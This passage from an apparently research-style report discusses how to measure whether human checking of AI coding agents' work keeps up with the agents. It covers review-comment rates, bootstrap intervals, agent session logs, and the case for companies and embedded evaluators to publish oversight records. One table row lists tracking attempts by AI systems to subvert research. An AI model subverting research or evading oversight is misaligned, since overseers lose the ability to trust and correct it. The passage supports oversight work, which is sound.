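The monthly figures also show that the decline sped up. Without detected AI use, the rate fell by an average of about 1.2% a month up to October 2025 and by 4.9% a month after that. But the first average covers a long stretch with no figures, so a sudden drop in the summer of 2025 could have produced the same result. GitHub still holds the records for those months, and anyone extending the series should collect them, along with a year or two of records from before 2024 to see whether comments were already declining.

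The next step is to replace "AI detected" with the name of a model. The name can come from the co-author lines in Claude Code's commits or from AgentLogs, which links sessions to pull requests. Pull requests that several models worked on should be a separate class. If a pull request has no recorded model, the researcher should leave it unlabelled rather than guess from release dates, because people switch models at different times.

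That slow switching is also useful because, for a few months after a release, some people on a project use the new model while others still use the old one. Comparing the two models within the same project and month removes the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as a new review rule, but not the effect of people giving the new model harder work.

Fixed weights can deal with part of that. The researcher sorts pull requests into classes by size and type, and calculates

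R = Σ wₖ rₖ

where rₖ is the comment rate in class k and wₖ is that class's share of the reviewed lines in the baseline period. Suppose small pull requests made up 25% of the lines in early 2024, with 10 comments per thousand, and large ones made up 75%, with 2. The overall rate is 4.0. Two years later, small ones make up only 10% of the lines and get 9 comments per thousand, while large ones get 1.8. The recorded rate has dropped by 37%, to 2.52, but with the old weights it is 3.6, a drop of 10%. Most of the apparent decline would then come from larger pull requests. Bodkin and colleagues don't split their published figures by size, so the real share is unknown.

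Each interval in the table covers the middle 95% of 2,000 bootstrap estimates. Each estimate is the rate recalculated from pull requests drawn at random from the data, with repeats allowed. This method treats every pull request as independent, but those in the same project share reviewers and habits. Drawing whole projects instead would give wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

Splitting the data by model widens the intervals further. In June 2026, the interval for pull requests with detected AI use extended about 12% on either side of the estimate. If four models shared those pull requests equally, each model's interval would extend about 24%. Combining three months of data would narrow that to roughly 15%, so quarterly points make more sense than monthly ones.

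The researcher should decide in advance what would count as no widening. For example, the rule could require the whole interval for the newer model to lie above 80% of the older model's rate. This is better than accepting any interval that includes zero change, because a small sample nearly always produces one. With intervals of 15%, a much stricter margin would be impossible to confirm.

Comments alone can't settle the question, since reviewers have less to say about cleaner code. The same rule should therefore apply to review coverage, and later fixes and reverts per thousand lines should not have risen by more than 20%. If comments fall while later fixes stay level, the result is unresolved. The existing figures, which compare periods rather than models, would pass on coverage and fail on comments. In June 2026, people reviewed 82% of pull requests without detected AI use and 75% of those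 with it, compared with about 78% in early 2024. Nobody has counted the later fixes in these projects.

### What nobody has recorded

The most important missing record is a repeated test in which comparable reviewers look for known errors in successive models' work. Nobody can fully recreate such a test later, even from saved outputs, because reviewers' skills and habits change.

There is also no long record of unspecified decisions, but AgentLogs might make it possible to build one. It covers 17 months and includes the request, the agent's steps and the resulting pull request for each task. Two people could each list the unspecified decisions in 20 randomly chosen tasks from each month, 340 in all. If each person spent three hours per task, this would take about 2,000 hours in total.

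Such a record would have gaps. Richards and colleagues note that the text that triggered a session, or a file of standing instructions, is often missing from the session's record. Someone unaware of those instructions would count too many decisions as open. Starting with tasks where a developer typed a prompt would be safest, though these may differ from tasks that began as a bug report. The original users also can't be asked which choices they would have made differently, so researchers could use the record to measure how much users left open but not how well the agent guessed.

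Even fewer usable records exist outside software. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* looked for a collection of other computer work to compare with SWE-chat. One candidate recorded only the type of action and the screen position for each step, with no text from the agent. Lawyers' or accountants' corrections to an agent's drafts would be more useful, but they are usually confidential.

### Who should collect the records

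Chan and colleagues would have AI companies collect most of the data, because only they have access to it. They want governments to set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals. Non-profit research organisations and other third parties would write the time-tracking software, design surveys and use public sources to estimate what they can, such as the number of researchers at each company.

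| Record | Who would work on it | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time | Companies, with software from third parties | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects at each level of review | Companies | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Companies, governments, and third parties for the survey | Low to moderate | High |
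| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Companies and governments | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| What agents may do without approval | Companies | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

The ratings come from Chan and colleagues and don't fit perfectly with their advice. They suggest that companies begin with time-tracking, permission lists and the survey on high-stakes decisions. They call the survey one of the most feasible places to start but rate it no more feasible than the defect record. For the verification gap, the defect record would be more useful than any of these three, since it connects the amount of checking to the errors that got through.

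Companies have commercial reasons to keep such records private. A high defect rate, for example, could alarm customers. They could reveal less by publishing an index. If a company set its escape rate for the first quarter of 2027 to 100 and reported 120 a year later, outsiders would learn that the rate had risen by a fifth, but not how high it was. The company would have to choose the starting quarter in advance, because otherwise it could pick an unusually bad one to make later results look good.

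Personal risks apply to public data too. Prompts can contain passwords or customers' details. Baumann and colleagues used software to remove names, contact details and credentials from SWE-chat before releasing it. AgentLogs keeps the account names of developers who never opted in to a study. Anyone could combine it with GitHub's review comments to work out how carefully a named volunteer checks code. A published series should therefore report figures only for whole projects or larger groups.

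Chan and colleagues also warn that outsiders may find it hard to verify figures that companies collect about themselves. They suggest that companies hire external organisations to collect the data under a standard procedure.

### Could embedded evaluators publish a series?

Independent evaluators now work inside two of the leading companies, and their terms appear to let them publish what they find. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), six METR employees have access similar to that of the company's own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

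METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models have improved is a partial precedent, and it drew on models that nobody outside the company could use. A trend line for checking would need different data, such as review records, later defects and agents' transcripts. Bodkin and colleagues suggest several measures that someone with access to the transcripts could calculate, including how concrete people's instructions are, which bears on the intent gap, and how often and how long people inspect an agent's output. Most of these are untested.

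Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company has committed to letting evaluators test how well its staff understand the work. Besides access, a series needs definitions that stay the same for years, even if the evaluators change, whereas a single investigation can adapt its definitions to whatever data the company has. The evaluators and the company could agree on the definitions, publication dates and permitted redactions before anyone sees the first result. If the company then withheld a figure, the report could show a gap for that quarter.

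Embedded evaluators may face the same pressure as comprehension auditors to avoid bad findings. If two organisations calculated the same series separately, it would be harder for either to soften the result.
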